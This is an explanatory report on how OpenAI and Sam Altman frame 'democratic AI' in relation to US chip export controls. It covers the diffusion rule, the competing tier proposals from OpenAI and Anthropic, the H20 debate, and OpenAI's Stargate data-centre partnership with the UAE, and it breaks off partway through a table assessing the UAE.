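# OpenAI and Sam Altman on chip export controls and "democratic AI"

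## Altman's 2024 op-ed and the chip rules of the time

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT, and Sam Altman is its chief executive. Since 2024, Altman and the company have described AI development as a contest between "democratic" AI, which the United States and its partners would build, and "authoritarian" AI, which governments such as China's would control. This description bears on which countries may buy the advanced American chips that AI systems need. The US government decides that through export controls, which forbid the sale of certain goods or technology abroad or require a license for it. Anthropic, a rival company that makes the Claude models, also supports chip controls and has wanted stricter ones than OpenAI has.

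### Why the United States controls AI chips

Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips wired together in data centres. A country without these chips will struggle to train the largest models, and in 2022 American companies, above all Nvidia, designed nearly all of the best chips. *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies), cites an estimate that Nvidia made 95 percent of AI chip sales in China.

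The official case for using that position was mostly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued new rules on 7 October 2022. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) justifies them on the grounds that China was using advanced chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and surveil its own citizens. Earlier controls, which tried to spare civilian buyers, had not had much success. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon chips to Chinese military supercomputing centres, but shell companies kept buying them, and one of the barred centres built new supercomputers with them. China also pursues "military-civil fusion", a policy of giving the army access to the best commercial technology.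 On CSIS's reading, Washington had concluded that it could keep advanced chips from China's army only by keeping them from all Chinese buyers.

The government also wanted a bigger lead. Three weeks before the rules came out, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, dropped the old aim of staying a couple of generations ahead of competitors and called for "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). Altman's later talk of keeping a lead is closer to this aim than to the argument about weapons.

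According to CSIS, the 2022 rules covered chips that could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and connect to other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition excluded game console chips, which are fast but don't need fast connections to other chips. Sellers needed a license for the covered chips, and BIS reviewed applications for China under a "presumption of denial", so the requirement worked as a ban. It also applied to foreign manufacturers, because they depend on American software and equipment. BIS also restricted sales of chip-making machines and their components to keep China from making the chips itself. These further restrictions were partly a response to critics of the chip ban, who had warned that Nvidia would lose its Chinese customers to Chinese competitors.

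BIS acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It checks how foreign buyers use what they buy, and it keeps the Entity List of companies that face tighter licensing. A committee that includes the State, Defense and Energy Departments also reviews changes to the list.

The rules needed fixing within a year. Nvidia and Intel released cut-down processors that stayed under the thresholds, and CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that BIS admitted these chips could train models almost as well as the best ones. Chips also reached China through smugglers. BIS tightened the thresholds in October 2023, and Rhodium Group's *All In* interprets the change as a warning to chip designers not to bother making special versions for China.

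By the summer of 2024, the US had a fairly clear chip export policy toward China but not toward the rest of the world. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia needed a license, buyers in many other countries needed none, and governments on several continents wanted large AI data centres of their own.

### The op-ed of July 2024

Altman's op-ed, "Who will control the future of AI?", appeared in The Washington Post on 25 July 2024. He described two futures. In one, the United States and its allies advance a global AI, spread its benefits and open access to it. In the other, "nations or movements that don't share our values" use the technology to entrench and extend their own rule. "There is no third option," he wrote, as Ma reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (2024). Altman said the United States was ahead, but that authoritarian governments would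 spend enormous sums to overtake it. If they succeeded, he argued, they would force American companies to share user data and would build new cyberweapons to use against other countries.

Altman asked government and industry to get four things right. The first was security against hackers stealing training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. The second was "significantly larger quantities" of infrastructure, from data centres to power plants. The third was "commercial diplomacy", which includes export controls. The fourth was a set of global norms for developing and deploying AI, for which he suggested an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency or a body like ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses.

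According to Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, Altman wanted "clarity around how the United States intends to implement export controls" and its rules on foreign investment. He also wanted "rules of the road" for which chips, training data and code the world's new data centres may house. Chavez, in *Sam vs Zuck*, quotes him as saying that some of this material is so sensitive that it may have to stay in the United States. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* described all this as a call for "additional" export controls, which goes further than Altman's wording. A company could want clarity because the rules are too loose or because they are too tight, and one that hopes to build data centres abroad would want to know where it may put them. In this passage, Altman does not specify which countries should or shouldn't get chips, or how many.

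The op-ed is also vague about who belongs to the coalition. Altman proposed, among other things, an investment fund to help countries expand their computing capacity. Lockwood's *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one* quotes the condition that the fund would serve countries "committed to abiding by democratic AI protocols". A monarchy could meet that condition, because it only tests what a country promises about AI.

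In a phone interview the day before publication, Altman told Axios that he was grateful for what the White House and Congress were doing but did not see "the level of seriousness that this warrants". He said the "small 'd' democratic" world had to win. He wanted state governments to do more about power, water and manufacturing, and he promised to work with whoever won the presidential election that November.

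The Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied Congress for binding safety rules, replied on the day the op-ed appeared. Its *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024) agrees with Altman on cybersecurity and clear export controls. The group's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, objected that these measures were not enough. He called the safety part of the agenda "vaporware" because Altman asked for investments that would benefit his business now and an international body in the distant future, but no immediate regulation. This seems a fair description of the four steps, since most of what Altman wanted soon was something OpenAI would need anyway, though that doesn't make him wrong about China. Scott Bade of the consultancy Eurasia Group made a similar point to GZERO Media, placing the op-ed among the many bids by new industries to become a "national champion" worthy of subsidy.

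### Assumptions behind the two-way choice

Altman treats a lead for American companies as a lead for democracy. He wrote that democratic AI was ahead "because our political system has empowered U.S. companies, entrepreneurs, and academics". That may explain the lead, but it does not show that the companies will use it democratically. A future in which a few private American firms control the most powerful systems, with little public say, fits neither of his descriptions well. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, raised this possibility in an essay the same week, warning against closed models controlled by a small number of companies. He had his own reasons for doing so, since, as Chavez points out, OpenAI earns its money by selling access to closed models, while Meta does not want to depend on another company's. But the concern is valid regardless of his motives, and it also underlies Green-Lowe's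 demand that Congress stop deferring to industry leaders.

The op-ed's binary is easier to defend on the question of agreement with China, which Altman never ruled out. Brookings' *Shifting Geopolitics in the Age of AI* (2024) records him as "generally hopeful", in a webinar eleven weeks before the op-ed, that the US and Chinese governments shared the goal of reducing catastrophic risk. He thought they should "try really hard" to agree on the highest-level safety issues. Chavez finds the same call for engagement in the op-ed itself. "No third option" is best read as a claim about who leads. Rivals can compete for the lead and still agree on a few prohibitions, as nuclear powers have done.

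An agreement becomes difficult if it would require slowing down. If second place means authoritarian control of the technology, no safety benefit is likely to justify giving up part of the lead, and each side has grounds to distrust the other's offer. Altman's position has since become more complicated. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to create international tools for deliberately slowing AI development if it began to escape human control. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Altman said OpenAI researchers had helped shape the letter, and he had talked with the White House about building such tools. An internationally managed slowdown looks a lot like a third option, alongside keeping the lead and accepting authoritarian control.

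Altman was also more candid about the countries in between in the May 2024 webinar than in the op-ed. He told Brookings that he wanted a US-led coalition but "a fairly broadly inclusive one", and that reserving AI data centres for the United States would not work. He described a tension between siding with America's allies and OpenAI's aim of benefiting all of humanity, including people under governments it disagrees with. He said the company debated this all the time and had no answer. The first trade-off he named was where to build data centres.

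### The diffusion rule of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or diffusion rule. It extended the license requirement for advanced chips to the whole world, with exceptions. The rule offered roughly the kind of clarity Altman had asked for, but it was far more detailed and much stricter than most of the industry wanted. BIS sorted countries into three groups, which most commentators call tiers.

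| Tier | Members | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies | No limit for companies with headquarters in these countries | No license for these companies, on security conditions |
| 2 | Most other countries | About 50,000 H100-equivalents per country; small orders exempt | Presumption of denial for local companies |
| 3 | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others under a US arms embargo, plus Macau | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

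Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) lists the 18 allies as Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and twelve European countries: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The tiers did not follow Altman's line between democracies and autocracies. Poland, the Baltic states, Greece, Portugal, India and Israel were all in Tier 2, along with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* infers that BIS also considered whether a country could be trusted to police the resale of chips. The fear was diversion, in which a permitted buyer passes chips, or access to them, to a barred country.

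BIS capped each Tier 2 country at 790 million units of processing performance through 2027. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time, counts for about 15,800 units, so the cap equaled 49,901 H100s. CSIS put the cost of that many chips at roughly $1.25 billion and noted that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 older and weaker ones. Because the cap limited total performance, a country buying newer chips would get fewer of them, such as about 13,200 of Nvidia's GB300s.

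Countries could get chips beyond the cap in several ways. A buyer could receive up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a license, and these did not count against the national total. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the overwhelming majority of chip orders were this small. A government that aligned its export controls with Washington's could double its country's cap to about 100,000. A Tier 2 company that met strict security standards could apply for its own allowance, which rose to 320,000 over two years. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New U.S. AI Diffusion Policy*, BIS set this allowance so that the company could train models about twelve months behind the frontier.

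American companies could win a general authorisation to build abroad. In return, they had to keep at least half of their advanced chips in the United States and at least three quarters in Tier 1 as a whole. They could place no more than 7 percent in any one Tier 2 country.

The control on model weights was new. It applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken more than 10^26 computing operations. Perkins Coie judged this to be about double the computation used to train the most advanced models then in existence, so the control affected nobody immediately. BIS did not control open-weight models, since anyone can download them, and it exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one. An American company could still run a controlled model in a Tier 2 country if it stored the weights securely.

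Oracle's executive vice president, Ken Glueck, argued that the caps were so low that Huawei would fill the gap, as it had in 5G networks. CSIS doubted that Huawei could do so soon, and worried more that Tier 2 countries would slowly build an alternative to American technology, probably on open models, in which China was strong. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* also questioned whether BIS could track the chips at all. The agency relied on buyers to report their own totals for small orders, and a buyer that had used up its allowance might buy through another company.

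The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) took effect on the day it was announced but gave exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply, which was also the deadline for comments. That left the incoming Trump administration to decide whether to keep the rule, and it withdrew the rule that May. In the meantime, OpenAI had proposed its own tiers.

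## The tiered export proposals of OpenAI and Anthropic, March and April 2025

In early 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) collected proposals for a national AI Action Plan. Anthropic sent its proposals on 6 March and OpenAI sent its own on 13 March. On 29 April Anthropic sent the Commerce Department a comment on the diffusion rule. Both companies would have kept the rule's three tiers, but OpenAI wanted to move many more countries into the top tier, while Anthropic wanted tighter checks on countries in the middle tier.

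*American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation and how best* (Meyer, 2025) compared these plans with those of Microsoft and Google. Microsoft also wanted a larger Tier 1, and Google disliked the whole rule because of the burden on American cloud companies. Of the four, only Anthropic asked for lower limits in Tier 2.

### OpenAI's market test and its tiers

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, signed the company's submission. Lehane (2025) argued that export controls should keep technology from China and also get as much of the world as possible to build on American AI. To measure this, he used two terms from business plans. The "total addressable market" is the whole world except China and its few allies, and the "serviceable addressable market" is the countries that prefer to build AI "on democratic rails". He argued that Washington should help as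 many of those countries as possible commit to democratic AI principles that the US government would write.

By this measure, every country that Washington turns away is a lost customer. Lehane proposed no similar measure for chips that leak to China, so an official who followed only the first measure would tend to let countries in.

Lehane defined democratic AI by three principles, none of which requires elections: free markets, freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools within common safety standards, and limits on governments using AI to control their citizens or coerce other states. Tier 1 would include American allies and other countries that commit to these principles and pose a fairly low risk of diversion. Tier 2 would shrink to countries with a history of letting controlled chips or other American technology reach Tier 3. Tier 3 would be China and a small group of countries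 aligned with it. Elsewhere in the submission, Lehane also put every country under a US arms embargo in Tier 3. That is a different list, because the US imposes embargoes for reasons unrelated to China.

These definitions leave a gap. Suppose an absolute monarchy has strict customs controls, is under no arms embargo and has no close ties to China. It fails the test of principles for Tier 1, but it has no history of chip diversion that would put it in Tier 2, and it doesn't belong in Tier 3 either. US officials could stretch Tier 2 to cover countries with poor civil liberties, or they could accept a promise about how the monarchy will use AI and admit it to Tier 1, which is the option the market test favours.

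It is also unclear what counts as a history of diversion. If a country's prosecutors catch a smuggling ring, the case is evidence both that chips were diverted and that the country enforces its laws.

Lehane wanted to abolish country caps on computing power in Tier 1. The 18 allies already in Tier 1 had no caps, so the change would help countries newly added to the tier. It might also apply to Tier 2, because Lehane presented the Tier 2 measures as additions to the Tier 1 steps, although he also called for stronger controls in Tier 2. He did not say how many chips a Tier 2 country could buy.

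In return, data centres in Tier 1 countries might have to meet security requirements, which Lehane said "could include" several conditions. Operators could have no dealings with the military or intelligence services of Tier 3 countries. Companies with headquarters in Tier 1 would have to keep control of the data centres and protect them against hackers, disloyal staff and theft of model weights. The data centres could not use Chinese equipment, such as Huawei's Ascend chips, or AI models that violate users' privacy or create security risks. Separately, Lehane wanted American diplomats to coordinate global bans on Huawei chips. Under these proposals, a Tier 1 country would get unlimited American chips but give up Huawei, the main alternative supplier.

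A Tier 2 country could move up by adopting the democratic principles and controlling chip diversion better. The US government would set up a transparent process to judge the country's progress and would help its government improve security. Until then, a buyer there could still get advanced chips if it met the Tier 1 security requirements and added further safeguards, including "hardware-enabled mechanisms" (protections built into the equipment).

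For Tier 3, Lehane proposed keeping the existing controls and suggested possibly extending them to chips for large-scale inference (running trained models) and reinforcement learning (a training method that rewards a model for good answers). Anthropic had made a similar but more specific request a week earlier.

### The technical case against the H20

Anthropic (2025) asked the government to control the H20, which Nvidia had introduced in 2024 for sale to China. The chip was legal to export because the export thresholds were based on how much arithmetic a chip could do, and the H20 is weak on that measure. It is a degraded version of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

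But a chip's performance also depends on its memory. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory. A chip that serves only a few requests at once spends much of its time waiting for that data, so good memory can matter more than raw computing power. The H20 has more and faster memory than the H100, which the US bans from sale to China. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* puts the H20's advantage over the H100 at 20 percent more tokens per second at peak, and 25 percent less delay between tokens when the chip handles few requests at once.

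Fast inference helps a developer train models as well as run them. In reinforcement learning, a model uses inference to attempt a problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the successful ones more likely. Developers also use inference to write synthetic training data, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 use more of it to give better answers. The H20 remains a poor chip for a model's initial training, so the value of banning it depends on how much of the work has moved from initial training to inference.

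The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* makes the fullest case that China was buying a dangerous number of H20 chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 1.3 million for over $16 billion, which would have more than doubled China's stock. The paper also argues that the orders were probably already illegal, because US rules barred the chip from Chinese supercomputers above a certain size. To comply, the buyers would have had to spread the chips over about 500 data centres with fewer than 2,700 each, which makes little sense when AI training benefits so much from having chips in one place. The paper recommends a new threshold based on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can move data to and from its memory.

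A ban makes less sense if Chinese buyers can turn to Huawei instead. The Institute for Progress estimated that Huawei's 910C chip had about 60 percent of the H100's inference performance, and that Huawei had stockpiled parts for only about a million 910Cs. A ban would therefore have hurt Chinese buyers, at least for a few years. The Trump administration restricted the H20 in April 2025 but later reversed the decision.

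Like Anthropic's request, OpenAI's suggestion about inference chips involved broader export controls, but Lehane named no chip and wrote only that the controls "could" expand.

### Anthropic's changes to the diffusion rule

The rest of Anthropic's March proposals concerned leaks through other countries. The diffusion rule rewarded Tier 2 governments that signed an agreement with Washington. Anthropic wanted to require such an agreement from any country at high risk of smuggling before it hosted data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. Under the agreement, the country's government would have to align its export controls with Washington's, take security measures against smuggling and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. In April Anthropic also proposed measures against remote access, in which a Chinese customer rents time on chips abroad.

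This would have tightened the rules for American cloud companies. The White House expected the rule's allowance of 7 percent per Tier 2 country to amount to hundreds of thousands of chips for a trusted company, and the rule didn't require the host government to sign anything.

Anthropic also wanted to lower the limit on small orders that needed no license, which was then about 1,700 H100s, or $40 million worth. It proposed no new figure and left the choice to the four members of the government's End-User Review Committee. And it asked for more money for BIS, which would have to review the extra applications.

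Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) repeated these requests and urged the administration not to pause the rule while revising it. Chinese firms were already stockpiling chips ahead of the 15 May compliance date, and a delay would give them more time to smuggle chips through third countries. Anthropic proposed that Tier 2 countries with strong data centre security and technology controls could get more chips or move up a tier. Unlike OpenAI's proposal, this involved no test of democratic principles. The monarchy that fits nowhere in OpenAI's scheme would stay in Tier 2 until its security was good enough, although Anthropic warned separately against relying on authoritarian hosts.

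The comment's evidence of smuggling is uneven. One ring sent 53,000 banned chips to China through a South Korean company, but they were worth $12 million in total, or about $230 each. An H100 cost roughly $23,500 by Anthropic's own figures, so these were not top AI chips. Anthropic also cites a smuggler who hid Intel desktop processors in a fake pregnancy bump. A case in Singapore, a Tier 2 country, is much better evidence. Prosecutors there alleged that local firms had run a $390 million scheme to send servers with Nvidia chips to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

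Anthropic also had an argument for caps that didn't depend on smuggling. It said chips and power-grid equipment were too scarce for companies to build enough data centres in the United States and abroad at the same time, and some foreign governments were offering large sums and plentiful energy. Anthropic warned that without caps, the United States could depend on foreign data centres within three to five years. It compared this danger to what had happened with solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, industries that Chinese firms now dominate. Under caps, a country that wanted large amounts of compute would have to invest in American facilities.

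The comparison is loose, since an American company could still own and run a data centre in Malaysia or Poland. The point about scarcity is more convincing, but it also serves Anthropic's interests, because chips that stay in the United States are easier for American AI developers to use. Japan and Norway had no caps, so caps wouldn't stop companies from building there. The limit there came from a separate requirement that American companies with a general authorisation keep half of their computing power in the United States.

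| Issue | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule | Keep three tiers but redefine them | Keep the rule, strengthen it and don't pause it |
| Tier 1 | Add countries with democratic AI principles and low diversion risk; no caps | Keep, with a possible way in for secure Tier 2 countries |
| Tier 2 | Only countries with a record of diversion | Keep caps; require agreements above 50,000 chips where smuggling risk is high |
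| Small orders without a license | No proposal | Lower the limit of about 1,700 H100s |
| Chips for China | Possibly control chips for inference and reinforcement learning | Control the H20 |
| Enforcement | Data centre security and a ban on Huawei chips | More money for BIS and agreements against smuggling |

### Ten orders of just under 1,700 chips

To see the difference, suppose that ten firms in a Tier 2 country with no record of diversion each order 1,690 H100s, at a cost of about $40 million per order. Together they would get 16,900 chips for about $400 million.

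Under the original rule, all ten orders go through without a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the limit at 26.9 million units of processing performance per buyer per calendar year, or 1,699 H100s. The seller has to ship directly to the buyer, obtain a certificate that the buyer is within its limit, and send the certificate to BIS within 30 days of the export. BIS therefore learns about the orders, but perhaps only after the chips have left.

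None of these chips count towards the national cap of about 50,000. The allowance renews every January, so if the ten firms repeat their orders in 2025, 2026 and 2027, they will together have 50,700 H100s, more than the country's cap.

Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) described the danger as people making "multiple purchases just under this limit". One firm can't lawfully do that, because the limit applies to its yearly total. A smuggler would need several firms or a false certificate.

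Under OpenAI's proposal, the outcome depends on whether the country has committed to democratic AI principles. If it has, it belongs in Tier 1, which has no cap, so the firms have no reason to split their orders. One firm could buy all 16,900 chips, subject to any security conditions Washington had imposed. If the chips then reached China, the importing country would have a record of diversion and could drop to Tier 2, but only after the chips had been diverted. If the country hasn't made the commitment, it falls between the tiers, and OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify which rules apply.

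Under Anthropic's version, the result depends on the new limit. If the government set it at 500 H100s, all ten firms would need licenses, and BIS would see ten similar applications before anything shipped. It would presume approval because the country is below its cap, so honest buyers would get their chips after some paperwork. The 16,900 chips would use up about a third of the cap. A smuggler could still avoid review by dividing the purchase among 34 firms instead of ten. That is harder to arrange but possible, and BIS would need enough staff to notice. The government-to-government agreement wouldn't apply, because the total is well under 50,000 chips.

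### How soon powerful AI arrives

Anthropic wanted strict controls at once partly because it expected "powerful AI" soon. It used the term for systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work on their own for days or weeks. In March 2025 it thought they could appear as early as late 2026 or 2027, and it added in its April comment that the first nation to build them would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Chinese chips were still far behind, so if the United States withheld its chips immediately, China would struggle to replace them before powerful AI arrived.

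The comment offers some evidence that compute was holding China back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that Chinese companies might need up to four times as much computing power as American ones to get the same results. According to the research group Epoch AI, American labs had increased their training compute fivefold each year since late 2021, while Chinese labs had increased theirs only threefold. At those rates, the gap would grow more than fourfold in three years.

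OpenAI also wrote that America's AI sector was approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that China was determined to overtake it by 2030. But Lehane gave no date for AGI and built the export policy around winning customers. OpenAI (2025), the company's web summary of the submission, drops the term AGI and changes the "freedom to access and benefit from AGI" to a freedom to benefit from "AI as it advances". The benefits of market share build up over many years, so OpenAI's emphasis on it makes most sense if the contest will be long. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) identified the basic disagreement over chip controls as whether transformative AI is two or three years away, or a decade or more.

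Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) replied directly to the argument for urgency, after President Trump had approved sales of the H200 to China. If superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people at all cognitive tasks, were close and required chips that only the United States had, a blockade might be worthwhile. But the article held that scaling, or improving models with more data and compute, seemed to have "hit a wall". In that case, controls would make American suppliers lose the top end of the world's largest chip market and help Chinese chipmakers take their place. Chinese companies had also produced capable models despite the controls, including one from Zhipu that relied on domestic chips.

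AI progress did not plateau. In April 2026, two months after the article appeared, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the model helped Firefox fix more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. Anthropic is describing its own model, but the example is hard to reconcile with a plateau. The Brookings argument that the case for strict controls would be weaker if progress stalled still holds, and whether the controls work remains an open question.

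CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* poses a more serious problem for Anthropic, because it suggests that China's chip shortage might become decisive only after powerful AI arrives. CSIS estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million. China could still gather enough of them in one place to match the largest American training runs, which then used about 100,000 chips, and possibly runs several times larger. The shortage would become decisive only when a single model needed millions of chips, perhaps by 2030. If powerful AI arrived in 2027, the controls might not have had time to stop China from building it too.

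Anthropic's case for controlling the H20 is sound even if CSIS is right about timing, for two reasons. First, a country needs compute not only to build a powerful model but also to run many copies of it and test new ideas, and the national total matters for those uses. Second, about 1.9 million of China's 4.6 million chips in the CSIS figures were H20s or a planned successor, the B20, so stopping those sales would have reduced the stock that China could concentrate in the near term.

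The claim that the moment for controls is "now—not later" is harder to assess, because Anthropic keeps renewing it. In May 2026 it expected transformative AI to arrive by 2028 and thought that tighter controls could still secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. This doesn't contradict the earlier forecast, but it means that the loss of the diffusion rule in May 2025 had not ended the chance to secure a lead. Anthropic also answered the objection that controls push China to make better chips of its own. It noted that Beijing had begun its main chip programs years before the controls, and cited a forecast that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

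Those figures also weaken OpenAI's case for winning markets quickly. Lehane warned that hundreds of billions of dollars in global funds could flow to Chinese-backed AI projects if the United States moved slowly. But a country can't build a large Chinese data centre if Huawei has few chips to sell it. OpenAI's concern is more plausible over a decade, or if countries turn to Chinese models that run on whatever chips they have. CSIS pointed out that the diffusion rule encouraged open models, since Tier 2 developers could exempt their models from US controls by publishing the weights.

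Short timelines are a good reason to keep chips from China, but they don't show that Poland or India needs a cap. To justify those caps, Anthropic has to rely on the risk of diversion and on its wish to keep data centres in America. When the Trump administration was considering a replacement for the rule, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed separating the two issues by keeping the tiers and cracking down harder on smuggling to China, while giving India, Israel and Poland better terms. It also recommended using chips as leverage in deals with states that were not firmly on either side, which had no clear place in OpenAI's tiers.

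## OpenAI for Countries and the data centre in the United Arab Emirates

On 7 May 2025, two months after proposing its export tiers, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a program to help foreign governments get American chips into data centres on their own soil. The first partner was the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven hereditary monarchies, a kind of state that did not clearly fit any of OpenAI's tiers.

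### The terms of the program

In a launch post, OpenAI (2025) offered to help a partner country build secure data centres at home, where the country could keep control of its data. OpenAI would provide a version of ChatGPT adapted to the local language and culture, partly to improve health care and education. It would keep improving the security of its models and of the data centres that run them. OpenAI and local investors would also pay for a national start-up fund. In return, the partner would invest in expanding Stargate, the data-centre project OpenAI had announced with SoftBank and Oracle that January. OpenAI wanted ten projects, each with a country or region, in the first phase.

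A country can take only part of the package. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* quotes Lehane as expecting some places to want only "an inference model for a specific purpose". This matters for export controls because a country that only uses ChatGPT over the internet imports no chips. In 2025 OpenAI also announced plans for data centres in Norway and the United Kingdom, both in Tier 1 under the diffusion rule. Its agreement with Greece, which was in Tier 2, covered ChatGPT for schools and support for start-ups.

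The US government can influence the data-centre deals because it can refuse to license the chips. OpenAI promised to coordinate the whole program with the government, and Axios reported that the two would work closely to decide where OpenAI could deploy its technology.

The launch post restates the three principles of democratic AI from Lehane's March proposal: user freedom, a free market and no government use of AI "to amass control". It also says that respecting democratic processes and human rights is critical. But it sets no test that a country must pass to join, and describes the candidates only as countries that "would prefer" to build on democratic AI.

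Ten days later OpenAI published a short paper on the program's security, with three main commitments:

- **Protecting the models.** Security would grow stricter as models became more capable. It would cover physical break-ins, hacking, disloyal staff and tampering with supplies, and would include protections built into the hardware.
- **Controlling personnel.** Nobody would get access to OpenAI's models, intellectual property or information systems without the company's direct approval, and OpenAI would monitor those who had it.
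- **Reviewing models before deployment.** OpenAI would assess the risks each time it deployed a new model, because some advanced models might be too dangerous to run in certain places.

The paper adds that OpenAI was talking to the officials who oversee export controls, and that it intended to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. These measures would make it harder for a host country, or a spy there, to steal a model. They would do little to stop a host government from using ChatGPT against its own citizens, since none of the three commitments concerns what customers do with the models. The paper also mentions no outside auditor, so OpenAI would be checking its own compliance.

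### Stargate UAE

On 15 May 2025 President Trump and the Emirati president unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest outside the United States. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the safeguards. The UAE promised strict measures against diversion, and the two governments would improve checks on customers. Only large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers could use the computing power.

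A week later, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a 1-gigawatt cluster on the campus, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The partners were Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco, SoftBank and G42, an Emirati AI company. According to TechGist Africa's *G42's Stargate UAE*, G42 would build the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, and Nvidia would supply its GB300 systems. The UAE would also "enable ChatGPT nationwide" and invest in Stargate's American sites. OpenAI did not say how much the UAE would invest. It mentioned a separate Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, which covers far more than AI.

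The first phase alone is large compared with the limits in the diffusion rule, which the Trump administration had withdrawn that month. If each GB300 takes about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 200 megawatts would run roughly 100,000 of them. The rule would have capped the UAE at about 13,200 through 2027, although American companies with a general authorisation could have placed more there. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, more than twice the old cap. UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch* credits the approval of chip exports to G42 with speeding up construction. But by the same rough estimate, 35,000 chips would use only about 70 megawatts, so filling the first phase would take further licenses for G42 or its American partners.

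The opening date has slipped within 2026. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi sovereign fund Mubadala, promised the first 200 megawatts for the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). By June the target was the end of the year, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported. On 17 November a press release on IT Business Net, *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), still described the 200 megawatts as "supposed to be live this year". OpenAI could still meet its original deadline of 2026, but it had little time left.

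War had meanwhile changed the plans for the rest of the campus. Iran began firing missiles and drones at its Gulf neighbours after the United States and Israel attacked it in February 2026. In March the strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the Emirati authorities now expect to spread most of the 5 gigawatts across the country and are considering air defences and underground sites. The $30 billion first phase should go ahead at its current site with some extra protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

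Some of OpenAI's models were running in the United Arab Emirates before anyone had reported the opening of Stargate UAE. In November 2026 Altman went to Abu Dhabi for the signing of four agreements, described in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026). Under one of them, OpenAI's models help officials check applications for permits and certificates against government rules, starting with food imports. Officials make the final decisions and can trace each assessment back to the rule behind it. Under another, Mubadala will use AI to analyse investments. Under a third, Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, will spend five years bringing OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools. The fourth concerns energy. The agreements are about using AI rather than buying chips, but the permit system runs on chips in Emirati data centres, through a local service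 that OpenAI provides.

### The Emirates and OpenAI's Tier 1 tests

An annual index of political rights and civil liberties from the research group Freedom House gives a rough idea of how the UAE would do on OpenAI's tests for Tier 1. Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026) rates the country "Not Free", with 18 points out of 100, including 5 out of 40 for political rights. Political parties are illegal, and the seven hereditary rulers ultimately hold all executive, legislative and judicial authority.

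OpenAI's principles don't mention elections, so the overall score is less useful here than the scores on particular questions. Some of the scores below come from Freedom House's separate index of internet freedom, where the UAE scores 28 out of 100.

| Test for Tier 1 | Evidence on the UAE | Result |
|---|---|---|
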